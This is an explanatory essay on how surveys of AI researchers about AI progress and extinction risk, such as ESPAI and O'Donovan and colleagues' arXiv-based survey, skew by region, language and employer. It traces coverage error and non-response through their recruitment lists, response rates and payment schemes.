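# Geographic and institutional skew in surveys of AI researchers

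## What does it mean for a survey to represent the world's AI experts?

In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published AI research answered a questionnaire from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In one question, they had to assume that machines will someday do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% for the worst category, for which the questionnaire gave human extinction as the example. This means at least half of the respondents gave that category 5% or more.

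Most people saw this figure in press coverage that overstated the respondents' standing. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* credited it to "the leading AI scientists" and described AI becoming uncontrollable first, though the question did not mention control. The median answer to a separate question that did mention control was 10%. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) called the respondents "the experts". IT Brew (2024) also called them "the experts" and reported the 5% median as the average, which was 9%.

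The questionnaire belongs to a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each round asks authors from leading AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones and how good or bad the consequences will be. The 2024 results did not come out until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, puts the median estimated probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% on the same question in the 2023 round.

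Governments also want to know what experts think, and some now commission international scientific reports meant to give many countries a shared account of the evidence. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI. Anyone drafting such a report can draw on ESPAI and a handful of similar surveys for expert opinion, but researchers in China, in poorer countries and at companies are thinly represented among the respondents. Whether that is a serious defect depends on whom the respondents are supposed to stand for, and survey designers and readers do not agree about that.

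### From the whole field to the people who answer

The *target population* is everyone whose views a survey is supposed to describe, such as all AI researchers in the world. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the organisers invite people. The people they invite are the *sample*, and those who reply are the *respondents*, though writers often call the respondents the "sample".

The sampling frame for ESPAI 2023 consisted of researchers who published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and wrote to all of those, so the frame and the sample were nearly the same. Of these emails, 1,607 bounced or failed. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead drew a random sample, inviting 99,516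 of the 165,226 authors they had gathered from AI-related papers in an online repository.

The *response rate* is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on what counts as an answer. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 7,595 people (7.6% of those invited) started the questionnaire, 5,318 (5.3%) completed it and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. The paper reports the 7.6% figure, while AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends ESPAI against its critics, gives 4% for that survey and 15% for ESPAI's own 2023 round. The 15% counts everyone who responded, including the one in twenty who did not finish, and excludes dead addresses from the number invited. ESPAI's 2023 rate is still well above the other survey's on any consistent count. Its 2024 round received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations (about 10%), and only 1,580 of those replies (8% of invitations) were included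 in the analysis.

Two different things can go wrong between the population and the published number, and an invented example shows where each comes in.

Suppose a field has 1,000 AI researchers. Six hundred publish at a big English-language conference, and the other 400 work for domestic firms or write for domestic journals. Half of the conference authors (300) think AI could end in catastrophe, and so do a quarter of the others (100), so the true share is 40%. A surveyor who invites all 600 conference authors and gets a reply from every one will find 50%. The extra ten percentage points are *coverage error*, which arises because some of the target population is not on the invitation list.

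Now suppose that worried authors find the subject more interesting, so 90 of the 300 worried authors reply but only 30 of the 300 others do. The surveyor reports that 75% are worried. The further 25 points are *non-response bias*, which arises because the invited people who reply differ in their views from those who don't.

Reminders and payments help with non-response but not with coverage, because they only reach people on the list. The errors may also cancel. If 30 of the worried authors and 45 of the unworried ones had replied, the surveyor would have reported 40%, which is exactly right, but the replies alone would not have shown that this was luck. Error bars don't protect against non-response or coverage errors either. Those in the paper by Grace and colleagues show the standard error, which measures only how far a result might vary by chance in the draw.

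Much of the public argument over the 5% has been about non-response. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey leaned towards alarm, and the reply from AI Impacts is mostly about who chose to take part. The invitation did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. This is fairly good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the figure, but it tells us almost nothing about people who were not among the invited authors.

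### Three meanings of "representative"

Critics who call a survey unrepresentative and researchers who defend it often mean different things by "representative." Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's history and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone," so one has to say in what respect something is representative, and of whom. Three senses of the word matter for surveys of AI researchers.

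In the most familiar, statistical sense, a set of respondents is representative if its shares match those of the population, so that a country with a fifth of the world's AI researchers supplies a fifth of the answers. Anders Kiaer, who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted an "approximate miniature" of the whole. Jerzy Neyman loosened this requirement in 1934, allowing a lopsided sample if the method behind it is sound. In modern practice, that means the surveyor knows each person's chance of selection and can correct for it by *weighting*, or counting some respondents more than others so that the result matches the population. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts for ten people, and someone with a one-in-two chance counts for two. Weighting cannot make up for excluding a group that had no chance of selection, because there is nobody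 to count more heavily.

When surveyors cannot calculate those chances, they can try to match the sample to the population on something they do know, such as region, and hope that this makes the sample's opinions representative too. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which people with left arms of average length are used to estimate the average length of right arms. The estimate is close because the two lengths are strongly correlated. Region and opinion about AI may be much less closely correlated, and matching regional shares improves the estimate only to the extent that they are.

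In a second sense, a survey is representative if it includes every substantial opinion in the field, whatever the proportions. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI hides the diversity and uncertainty among researchers by asking for probabilities. They instead asked researchers an open question about what one thing most worries them about AI, and sorted the answers into 51 categories. They describe their method as purposive convenience sampling, which suits a study of how many kinds of worry there are. But their abstract reports that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first, and estimating that share requires a sample that is representative in the statistical sense.

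In the political sense, a body is representative if every region or country has a member who can speak for it. This affects whether people accept the result as legitimate, as well as whether it is accurate. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the panel has a claim to be representative in this sense, though its makeup does not match that of the profession.

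Suppose that the 1,000 researchers of the invented field live in ten countries: 500 in one, 420 in another, and ten in each of the remaining eight. A sample of 50 that exactly matches these shares has 25 people from the largest country, 21 from the next and four from the eight small ones, so it includes no one from at least four of them. A panel with one delegate per country includes every country, but gives only a fifth of the seats to the two countries where 92% of the researchers live. Both methods can also miss unusual views. If 20 of the 1,000 researchers hold some unusual opinion, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about one time in three. The panel may well miss them too, since it would include one only if a government happened to nominate them.

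A survey's size does not settle whether it represents the world's AI experts, although researchers advertise it. Grace and colleagues called their survey the largest of its kind, and O'Donovan and colleagues now think theirs is. George Gallup argued against judging polls by their size in the 1930s. He attributed the *Literary Digest*'s failure to predict the 1936 American election to its faith in a large number of replies.

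How representative a survey needs to be depends on the claim. In the 2023 round, 38% of those who answered the long-run question, about a thousand published AI researchers, put at least 10% on extremely bad outcomes. One reason AI Impacts gives for the project is that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about extinction. A thousand counterexamples are enough to refute that, however skewed the sample was. "The median AI expert says 5%" is a much more demanding claim, because it requires a statistically representative sample from a defined population of AI experts.

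### Who counts as an AI expert

No register of AI experts exists. Unlike doctors and lawyers, AI researchers don't need a licence, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that they found no ready list to use as a sampling frame. Surveyors therefore use an existing list, and their choice of list determines who counts as an expert. At least four groups could reasonably be called AI experts.

Authors at the main conferences are the easiest experts to find, because their names are on the papers, and they know the technical work. Engineers at companies build the systems that most people worry about, but many of them publish little. Portfolio reports a warning from ESPAI's makers that staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are probably underrepresented in the 2024 results, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. People who study AI's effects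 on jobs, elections or courts may know more about its consequences than either group. O'Donovan's team included some of them by listing social scientists who write about AI, whereas the venues that AI Impacts used publish mainly technical work.

Specialists in catastrophic risk are a small community with strong views. The non-profit Palisade Research has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big labs, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports some of what they said. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. The interviewers found people through their own contacts, ended up with many safety staff, and say the group is not representative. Its members are still experts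 by almost any standard, and a survey of their colleagues would probably give a very different median estimate from a survey of people who design image classifiers.

Other organisers have defined experts differently. Among the studies that O'Donovan's team reviews, Bao and colleagues wrote to people listed as corresponding authors on articles in Web of Science, an index of journals. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received responses from 475 of its own members, and the Pew Research Center had 1,013 respondents whom it called "AI experts". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, "the median expert" is a member of a standing panel that the institute questions repeatedly. Headlines about "experts" in these four surveys may therefore refer to populations that hardly overlap.

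A case described by Chasalow and Levy helps clarify what it means to represent a group. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every American town to choose a man of good judgement to estimate the local harvest, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These crop reporters were valuable because they were unlike other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department had farmers report only on their own farms. From then on each farmer served as an example of farmers in general, so it mattered whether those who replied resembled the rest.

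AI researchers can be surveyed as informants, like crop reporters, or as examples of a group, like the farmers of the 1920s. Müller and Bostrom's early poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), treated them as informants, seeking the probabilities that "the best experts" assign to high-level machine intelligence. On that view, a narrow list of strong researchers is acceptable if they are good judges of the question, but they may well not be. Grace and colleagues say that their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, because it has not happened yet. O'Donovan and colleagues reject the use of researchers as informants. They argue that researchers have no privileged access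 to the future and are of interest for what they think and how they differ. Respondents are then examples, and the result is flawed if any group is missing.

The choice of definition also affects whether a survey has a geographic gap. O'Donovan's team sent a questionnaire in English to people who had published in English, and warns readers of both facts in the paper. If "AI expert" means someone who builds AI systems, the survey misses an engineer in Shenzhen who writes only in Chinese, for colleagues inside one company. That engineer is outside the target population if the term means an author at six international venues.

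## Who has answered the main surveys of AI researchers?

Most respondents to the best-known surveys had recently published at a few machine-learning conferences. Where organisers counted respondents by residence, a minority lived in Asia and almost nobody lived in Africa. Counting the same people by where they came from gives very different results, because many researchers from Asia work on other continents. There are fewer figures on employers than on region.

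ESPAI is the longest-running of these surveys. For the 2016 and 2022 rounds, AI Impacts contacted only NeurIPS and ICML authors, and in 2022 only a random half of them, because it had split the addresses with another survey team. It added the other four venues in 2023. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 took part. Noemi Dreksler worked on that survey and is the first author of another, fielded in 2024 and published in 2025.

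The surveys by O'Donovan's team, at University College London, and by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) drew on wider lists.

The remaining two are panels of people whom the organisers judged to be experts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and puts the same questions to experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave that opened on 20 April 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

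| Survey | Fielded | Whom the organisers invited | Respondents | Region, sector and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | – |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | By first degree: Asia 39%, Europe 31%, North America 26%, elsewhere 4% (of 1,609) |
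| Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 540 counted by residence | By residence: Asia 18%, Africa one person. By origin: Asia 49% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | – |
| AAAI | Published 2025 | AAAI members | 475 | – |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2025 or earlier | Random sample of authors of AI-related papers | 4,260 | By country of work: USA 25%, UK 11%, China 8%. Questionnaire in English |
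| LEAP | From April 2026 | A standing panel | – | – |
| Delphi study | Published 2026 | People with a record of work on AI risk | 272 | North America 43%, Europe 36%, Asia 8% (of 211). Companies 17% (of 227) |

A dash means that the table gives no figure, not that none exists.

The four ESPAI rounds in the respondent column add up to 5,448 sets of answers, but from fewer people, since Grace and colleagues say that many researchers have taken the survey before. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round had more respondents (2,778).

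Grace and colleagues also review some smaller surveys, none of which tried to cover AI researchers worldwide. One from 2022 got answers from 327 of 6,323 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, and one from 2023 got answers from 216 computer science professors. A forecasting tournament in 2022 included 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks.

### The conference authors

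Grace and colleagues gave a regional breakdown for the 2023 round of ESPAI on a chart about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for machines that outdo human workers at every task. Of the people on the chart, 624 took their first degree in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere.

These numbers add up to 1,609, well short of 2,778. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. Only 1,714 people gave a usable forecast for HLMI, and 105 of them do not appear under any region. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the 1,609 are probably similar to the rest, and the regional shares should hold for the whole round to within two or three percentage points.

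The categories are very coarse. "Asia" combines China with India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so the paper doesn't show how many respondents came from China. A bigger problem is that the meaning of "Other" changes. On the HLMI chart, it means the 72 people who studied outside Asia, Europe and North America. In a table of views on HLMI's long-run effects, Grace and colleagues list only Asia, North America and "other location", which must therefore include Europe. If the mix was the same for that question, nearly nine in ten people in "other location" were European, so that row is a poor guide to opinion in Africa and Latin America.

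The paper's figures on venues use another denominator, the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, including 492 who answered nothing. Grace and colleagues say that 58% of these participants (1,895) had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences from the earlier rounds. The other 1,375, about two-fifths, had published only at the four added venues and would not have been invited under the old rule. Adding these venues makes the rounds harder to compare, though Grace and colleagues found that the newcomers held similar opinions to the others.

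Respondents were fairly early in their careers, with a median of five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest. About one in ten was a woman, compared with 26% in the Delphi study (71 of the 269 who stated a gender).

### Living in Asia and coming from Asia

Someone who earned an undergraduate degree in Beijing and now works in California counts as Asian by region of origin and North American by region of residence. A survey can include many such people and still have very few respondents who live in China.

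Dreksler and colleagues recorded both where respondents lived and where they came from. In their survey, 18% of respondents lived in Asia and 49% came from there. If the two percentages refer to the same people, at least 31% of all respondents came from Asia but lived elsewhere, which is at least 63% of those who came from Asia. Both shares are a little higher if some of those living in Asia had moved there from other continents.

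Half of the survey's respondents are Asian, but fewer than one in five are in Asia.

The 39% figure for Asia in ESPAI's 2023 round is based on where respondents took their first degree, and Grace and colleagues print no count by residence. Dreksler's team also surveyed authors at leading AI venues, so its ratio of Asian residents to people of Asian origin gives a rough guide. If that ratio held in ESPAI, about 14% of the 2023 respondents would have lived in Asia. This is only an estimate, since the two surveys did not use identical lists and "came from" may not mean the same as "took a first degree in".

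First degrees are an imperfect measure of origin. ESPAI counts a student who leaves India at 18 for an American university as North American, but one who leaves after a first degree there as Asian. The share of respondents who grew up in Asia may therefore well be above 39%.

AI Impacts seems to have mixed up where researchers are based with where they did their undergraduate study. The team looked up public information on 369 people who had replied to its survey and 589 who had not. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues write that people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, but the AI Impacts FAQ gives the same figure for people who studied there as undergraduates. By Dreksler's figures, one of these groups could be more than twice the size of the other.

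If the *FAQ* is right, about 46% of the people invited had Asian first degrees, since this group made up 39% of respondents and replied at 84% of the average rate. If the paper is right, this calculation fails, because nobody has published the share of respondents who lived in Asia. The paper's wording may be more accurate, because it is easier to find out where a researcher works than where they studied 15 years ago, but neither document settles the question.

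Whether it is better to count respondents by residence or by origin depends on the question. A government that wants the views of researchers working in its country needs a count by residence, while someone who thinks upbringing or schooling shapes attitudes to technology needs a count by origin. A survey can represent a region well by one measure and badly by the other, so a single figure for "Asian respondents" is of little use unless the author says which measure it uses.

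### China

Critics of these surveys often say that few Chinese researchers answer them. Testing this requires comparing the Chinese share of respondents with the Chinese share of AI researchers worldwide, and the worldwide share is harder to find.

Any worldwide count of AI researchers depends heavily on the list it uses. In the two largest surveys, O'Donovan's list had more than seven times as many names as the one for ESPAI 2023, and neither is a census. A country with many authors at top conferences would have a larger share of the ESPAI list, and a country whose researchers mostly write for domestic journals would be underrepresented on both. The count also depends on whether people are assigned to the country where they work or the country where they studied, and Dreksler's figures suggest how many people would be counted under a different country as a result.

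The claim about China can be tested without an agreed world total by comparing countries within one survey. Of O'Donovan's respondents, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. If these are shares of all 4,260 respondents, they amount to roughly 1,070, 470 and 340 people. China has about twenty times Britain's population and is, with the United States, one of the two leading countries in AI. It has more AI researchers than Britain by any plausible count, yet the survey has about four British respondents for every three Chinese ones.

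Chance cannot explain the low share of Chinese researchers among respondents. The team invited a random 60% of everyone on its list, so the people invited must have closely resembled the full list. Either Chinese researchers were scarce on the list or they replied less often, and probably both. The list came from papers in English and the questionnaire was in English, and either would tend to reduce the number of Chinese respondents.

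The size of the gap depends on the missing world figure. If China had a tenth of the world's AI researchers, a proportional sample would have included 426 people from China, not far above the 340 or so who answered. If it had a fifth, the sample would have included 852, about two and a half times as many as answered. If it had three-tenths, the sample would have included 1,278, nearly four times as many. Each of these assumptions could be defended under some definition of an AI researcher, but the first would give China fewer researchers than Britain would have if its share of the world's researchers matched its share of the respondents.

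These figures count respondents by the country where they work. Chinese researchers at American and British universities are part of the 25% and the 11%, so the share of respondents originally from China must be higher than 8%, perhaps much higher.

ESPAI provides less detail. A substantial share of its respondents, 39%, had first degrees from Asia, but the paper gives no figure for China by either measure. Grace and colleagues also mention no translation of the questionnaire, so it probably reached only people comfortable in English, as authors at these conferences are likely to be.

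The Delphi study has the clearest shortage of participants from Asia, with only 17, compared with 15 from Oceania, the region that includes Australia and New Zealand. It accepted people with at least two years of professional work on AI risk or at least three substantive publications, and 228 of the 272 participants met both criteria. They are therefore specialists in AI risk, and nearly half (125 of 272) listed AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones among their areas of expertise. Such specialists may be concentrated in English-speaking countries, but it is hard to believe that Asia has only slightly more of them than Oceania. Recruiting through personal or professional contacts could easily produce that result.

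The study's figures of 43% for North America and 8% for Asia are shares of the 211 experts whose region is known, and exclude the other 61. Of all 272 experts, 33% are known to be from North America and 6% from Asia. If all 61 were from Asia, its share would be 29%. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could be a few points above or below 8%.

Few Chinese researchers answered O'Donovan's survey, counting by country of work, and the same is very probably true of the Delphi study. ESPAI probably also had few respondents living in China, judging by how many of Dreksler's Asian respondents had left Asia. Nobody has shown that the surveys had few respondents who came from China.

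### Poorer countries

The evidence is much less mixed for Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia, because counting by origin does not raise their share much.

O'Donovan's survey did best at reaching researchers in low- and middle-income countries. It had 714 respondents working in 47 of them, about one in six of all its respondents. But the World Bank, which groups countries by national income per person, counts China and India as middle-income, and 60% of the 714 worked in one of those two. The other 45 countries supplied about 286 respondents, an average of six each and about 7% of the total.

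An estimated 90 respondents came from India. China and India together had about 430 of the 714, and China's 8% of the whole sample is about 340. Because the published percentages are rounded, the real number for India could be anywhere from about 60 to about 110. Britain had around five times as many respondents as India.

The other surveys had fewer people to begin with. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 72 respondents took their first degrees outside Asia, Europe and North America. That group covers Africa, Latin America and Oceania together, and some of them presumably studied in Australia. Dreksler and colleagues had one respondent living in Africa. The Delphi study had two people from Africa, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and six from the Middle East, which includes some rich countries. Those three regions had 11 people in total, compared with 15 from Oceania.

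Only one of the 540 respondents to Dreksler's survey was African. If Africans made up 1% of a population, a random sample of 540 would include five or six of them on average, and the chance of getting one or none would be under 3%. African authors therefore probably either made up less than 1% of the people on Dreksler's list or were less likely than others to reply. A lower reply rate would be non-response. A list with so few African authors would be no fault in a survey of leading conferences, but it would be coverage error in a survey of the world's AI researchers.

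Numbers this small also limit what the responses can show. Even if the 72 ESPAI respondents in the "other" group were a perfectly random sample of their regions, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way if half of them agreed with a statement. For the Delphi study's 17 Asian experts it would be about 24 points, so a finding of 50% would be compatible with anything from about a quarter to three-quarters. Two people from Africa are too few for a useful estimate. O'Donovan's 286 could support an estimate to within about six points, but only for 45 countries taken together, and researchers in countries as different as Brazil and Nigeria may have little in common beyond their shared World Bank classification.

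The term "Global South" makes the claim harder to test because it usually includes China and India. By that definition, O'Donovan's survey has a respectable number of respondents from the Global South, but most of them come from those two countries, which have large AI sectors. Outside China and India, very few researchers from poorer countries have answered any of the surveys for which counts exist.

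### Researchers in companies

The claim that few people from industry answer is probably true, but the published figures support it less directly than one might expect.

Grace and colleagues compared the answers of ESPAI respondents in industry and academia but did not report how many belonged to each group. Using public information, they found that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The industry share of respondents therefore depends on the share among non-respondents, which the paper does not give. If a third of non-respondents worked in industry, about a fifth of respondents did, and if a tenth of non-respondents did, about 6% of respondents did.

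The Delphi study does count its experts by type of organisation, but as with region, the information is missing for many of them (45 of 272). Of the other 227, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations, together 69%. Another 39 worked for companies, including nine at frontier AI companies, while 12 worked for government and 20 for other organisations.

It is hard to say whether nine is too few. The study was about ranking AI risks, and a university researcher or a civil servant may have as much to contribute to that as an engineer at a frontier lab. But people at those labs build the systems and can see them before release. Nine people cannot represent several competing companies with different safety policies, and the total doesn't show whether they all came from the same one.

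There is also no good world figure to compare these industry shares with, because many people in industry have employers who do not want them to publish, so they never appear on lists of authors. This problem does not apply to region, since a researcher in China who publishes at an international conference appears on the same lists as one in Canada. Suppose a company has 1,000 people working on AI and 50 of them write papers. A survey of authors and a count of the world's AI researchers based on papers would both miss at least 95% of the company's staff. Agreement between the survey's industry share and the count would therefore not show that industry was properly represented.

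Classifying researchers by the affiliations on their old papers would also put too many of them in academia. ESPAI's 2023 invitations went to people who had published in 2022, and some students among them will have taken jobs at companies before they received the questionnaire. Others hold posts at both a university and a company. A survey that asks respondents for their current employer avoids this problem.

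The shortage is likely to be worst among people whose sector and country are both underrepresented, such as engineers in Shenzhen who write only in Chinese. Counting respondents by country of origin instead of residence would not fix this, because the many Chinese graduates who answered from American universities do different work for different employers. We would need separate evidence to show that their opinions are a good substitute.

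## How does the way a survey recruits people shape who answers?

To recruit respondents, survey organisers choose a list of people, look for their addresses and decide whether to pay them. Each step loses a larger share of some kinds of researchers than of others. Grace and colleagues describe their recruitment for the 2023 round of ESPAI in enough detail to trace these losses from one stage to the next.

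### From six venues to 2,778 replies

| Stage of ESPAI 2023 | People left | Share of names | Who drops out at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 at one of the six venues | About 21,800 | 100% | People who published elsewhere, in another year or not at all |
| AI Impacts found an email address | 20,066 | 92% | Authors who are hard to trace |
| The address worked | 18,459 | 85% | Probably many people who had changed jobs |
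| Opened the questionnaire | 3,270 | 15% | People who missed, ignored or refused the invitation |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 13% | People who looked and left |
| Finished | About 2,640 | 12% | People who gave up part of the way through |

Measured against all the names, the published response rate of 15% becomes 13%.

The biggest loss comes before the top row of the table, and it can't be measured because nobody has counted the world's AI researchers. To get on the list, a person needed a paper at one of six English-language venues in 2022. This excluded researchers who published that year only in Chinese-language journals or at specialist computer vision conferences, those whose submissions were all rejected, and those who spent the year building a product.

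Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the list also left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. The omission matters because ESPAI includes questions about how much concern misinformation, inequality and biased systems deserve. Researchers who specialise in those problems were invited only if they had also published at one of the six venues.

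AI Impacts collected the names of all authors, so a student who helped with one experiment counts the same as a professor with fifteen papers. Machine learning papers often have several student authors. That probably helps explain why at least half of the respondents had spent five years or less in their main area of AI.

AI Impacts looked for addresses in the papers themselves, then in other AI publications and other sources, but failed to find them for about 1,700 names. Grace and colleagues don't break this group down, but a student with one paper is harder to trace than a professor with a web page. Matching an address to the right person is also harder when several researchers share a name, as often happens with Chinese names in the Latin alphabet. Still, these people were only 8% of the list, so adding them could have changed any group's share of the invitations by at most eight percentage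 points, and probably much less.

Another 1,607 emails bounced or failed. Students often lose their university address when they graduate, and many then join companies. Some old mailboxes still accept mail that nobody reads. Their owners would count as people who chose not to reply, although they never saw the invitation.

### Payment and reminders

AI Impacts tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50, or a charitable donation of the same value, to a random 5% of its list, about a thousand people, and offered nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate. AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. It estimated that the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, which made the reward worth nearly $190 an hour.

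The payment company barred some participants from receiving rewards, and the invitation warned that people in some countries could only direct the money to charity. If the pilot is any guide, researchers in those countries had less reason to answer and will have answered less often. Grace and colleagues don't count the people affected or name the countries, though it matters a good deal whether China was one of them.

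Where the payment worked, $50 was presumably more attractive to a doctoral student in a poor country than to a senior engineer in California. This should have raised replies from poorer countries relative to rich ones, and from universities relative to companies. Both effects are guesses, because no one has published reply rates for the paid and unpaid groups by country or employer.

Reminders also mattered. The 2023 ESPAI was open to most people from 15 to 24 October, and in those ten days they received an invitation and four reminders, after an announcement the week before. In the 2022 round, AI Impacts got replies from 8% or 9% of recipients after the first email, depending on the version, and from about 17% after several reminders. So around half of the people who eventually answer ESPAI don't respond to the first email. A survey that sent only one email would mainly get answers from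 people who are keen or have time to spare.

### Which invited people replied

Few surveys of AI researchers check who didn't reply. Grace and colleagues did so for ESPAI 2023, using random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public information to make their best guess at each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

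The average response rate was 15%, but only about 9% of industry researchers replied (61% of the average rate), along with 10% of women (66%), 10% of researchers with at least 1,000 citations (69%) and 13% of people in Asia (84%).

Industry researchers replied to the survey by Grace and colleagues at three-fifths of the average rate. The abstract of the journal version therefore gives a generous summary in stating that "most groups responded at similar rates", though this may be true if one counts every group they compared.

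The estimates are also rough. Women made up about a tenth of each sample, so the 66% depends on a few dozen women in each. The 84% for Asia is more reliable if it describes people who took their first degree there than if it describes people who live there. People with Asian first degrees were 39% of respondents, and among them chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. If the figure describes people living in Asia, and they were around 14% of respondents, chance would produce it about one time in five.

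An earlier survey supports some of these findings. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared people who answered its 2019 questionnaire with those who did not. Respondents were more likely to work in academia and had lower h-indexes, which combine how much researchers publish with how often others cite their work. The two surveys were four years apart and both found that company researchers and prominent researchers reply less, so this pattern is probably real.

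The same project's evidence on Asia is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, and 84 replied. Of these, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. If those percentages cover everyone, about 13% of the Asian-educated group replied, compared with about 27% of the rest. But when Zhang's team considered all the demographic traits together, none had a statistically significant link with replying. With only 84 replies, such an analysis can easily miss a real difference.

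These checks are useful, but they only cover people on the list. All 369 respondents and all 589 non-respondents had published at one of the six venues in 2022. In the invented field from earlier, the surveyor invites the 600 conference authors but not the 400 other researchers. Suppose that exactly a fifth of the worried conference authors reply, and exactly a fifth of the others on the list. A comparison of respondents with non-respondents would find no difference, but the survey would still report that 50% of researchers are worried when the true figure is 40%.

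Even if every group had replied to the AI Impacts survey at the same rate, the respondents would have been a fair sample only of the authors AI Impacts could contact. For Asia, the contact list probably matters more than the reply rates. Following up with people with Asian first degrees until they replied at the same rate as everyone else could not have raised their share of respondents above their share of the list, which depends on who had papers at the six venues.

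Grace and colleagues also had to rely on traits they could look up, which don't include whether a non-respondent reads English comfortably or thinks the subject is silly.

### Other lists, other people

O'Donovan and colleagues found researchers to survey through arXiv, a website where people post papers, often before any journal or conference has reviewed them. They took 43,325 papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 to its sections on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language, then drew a random sample from the people who wrote them.

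Recruiting from arXiv reaches people whose work was rejected by, or never submitted to, the venues ESPAI draws from. The team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it, and these researchers made up 23% of respondents. It also brings in scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool. Even so, 75% of respondents described their jobs as mostly involving AI, and another 20% chose "somewhat".

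Recruiting this widely has drawbacks. When invitations went out on 20 June 2024, some of the papers were more than four years old, so many addresses may have been out of date. The team did not pay respondents and sent two reminders. The survey also relied on English, so the arXiv list and the ESPAI list miss the same researchers in China.

Bao and colleagues contacted only corresponding authors in Web of Science (the people a paper lists as its contacts) and received 2,352 responses, a rate of 8%. AI Impacts points out that most machine-learning research is published at conferences. A journal index like Web of Science is therefore likely to include more people who apply AI to medicine or engineering and fewer who design new models. Corresponding authors may also be more senior than their co-authors.

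O'Donovan's team invited every author and had a response rate of 7.6%, almost the same as the survey that invited corresponding authors. They infer that choosing corresponding authors made a negligible difference. That may be true of the response rate, but two surveys with equal rates can have quite different respondents, and these two also used different databases.

Surveys that recruit from lists of authors miss engineers who don't publish. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey by a single researcher, could include them because it accepted anyone with either at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. The researcher emailed 1,090 people and reports a response rate of 10%, or roughly 109 people. No directory of engineers who don't publish exists, so someone has to find them one at a time, and who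 gets invited depends on where that person looks.

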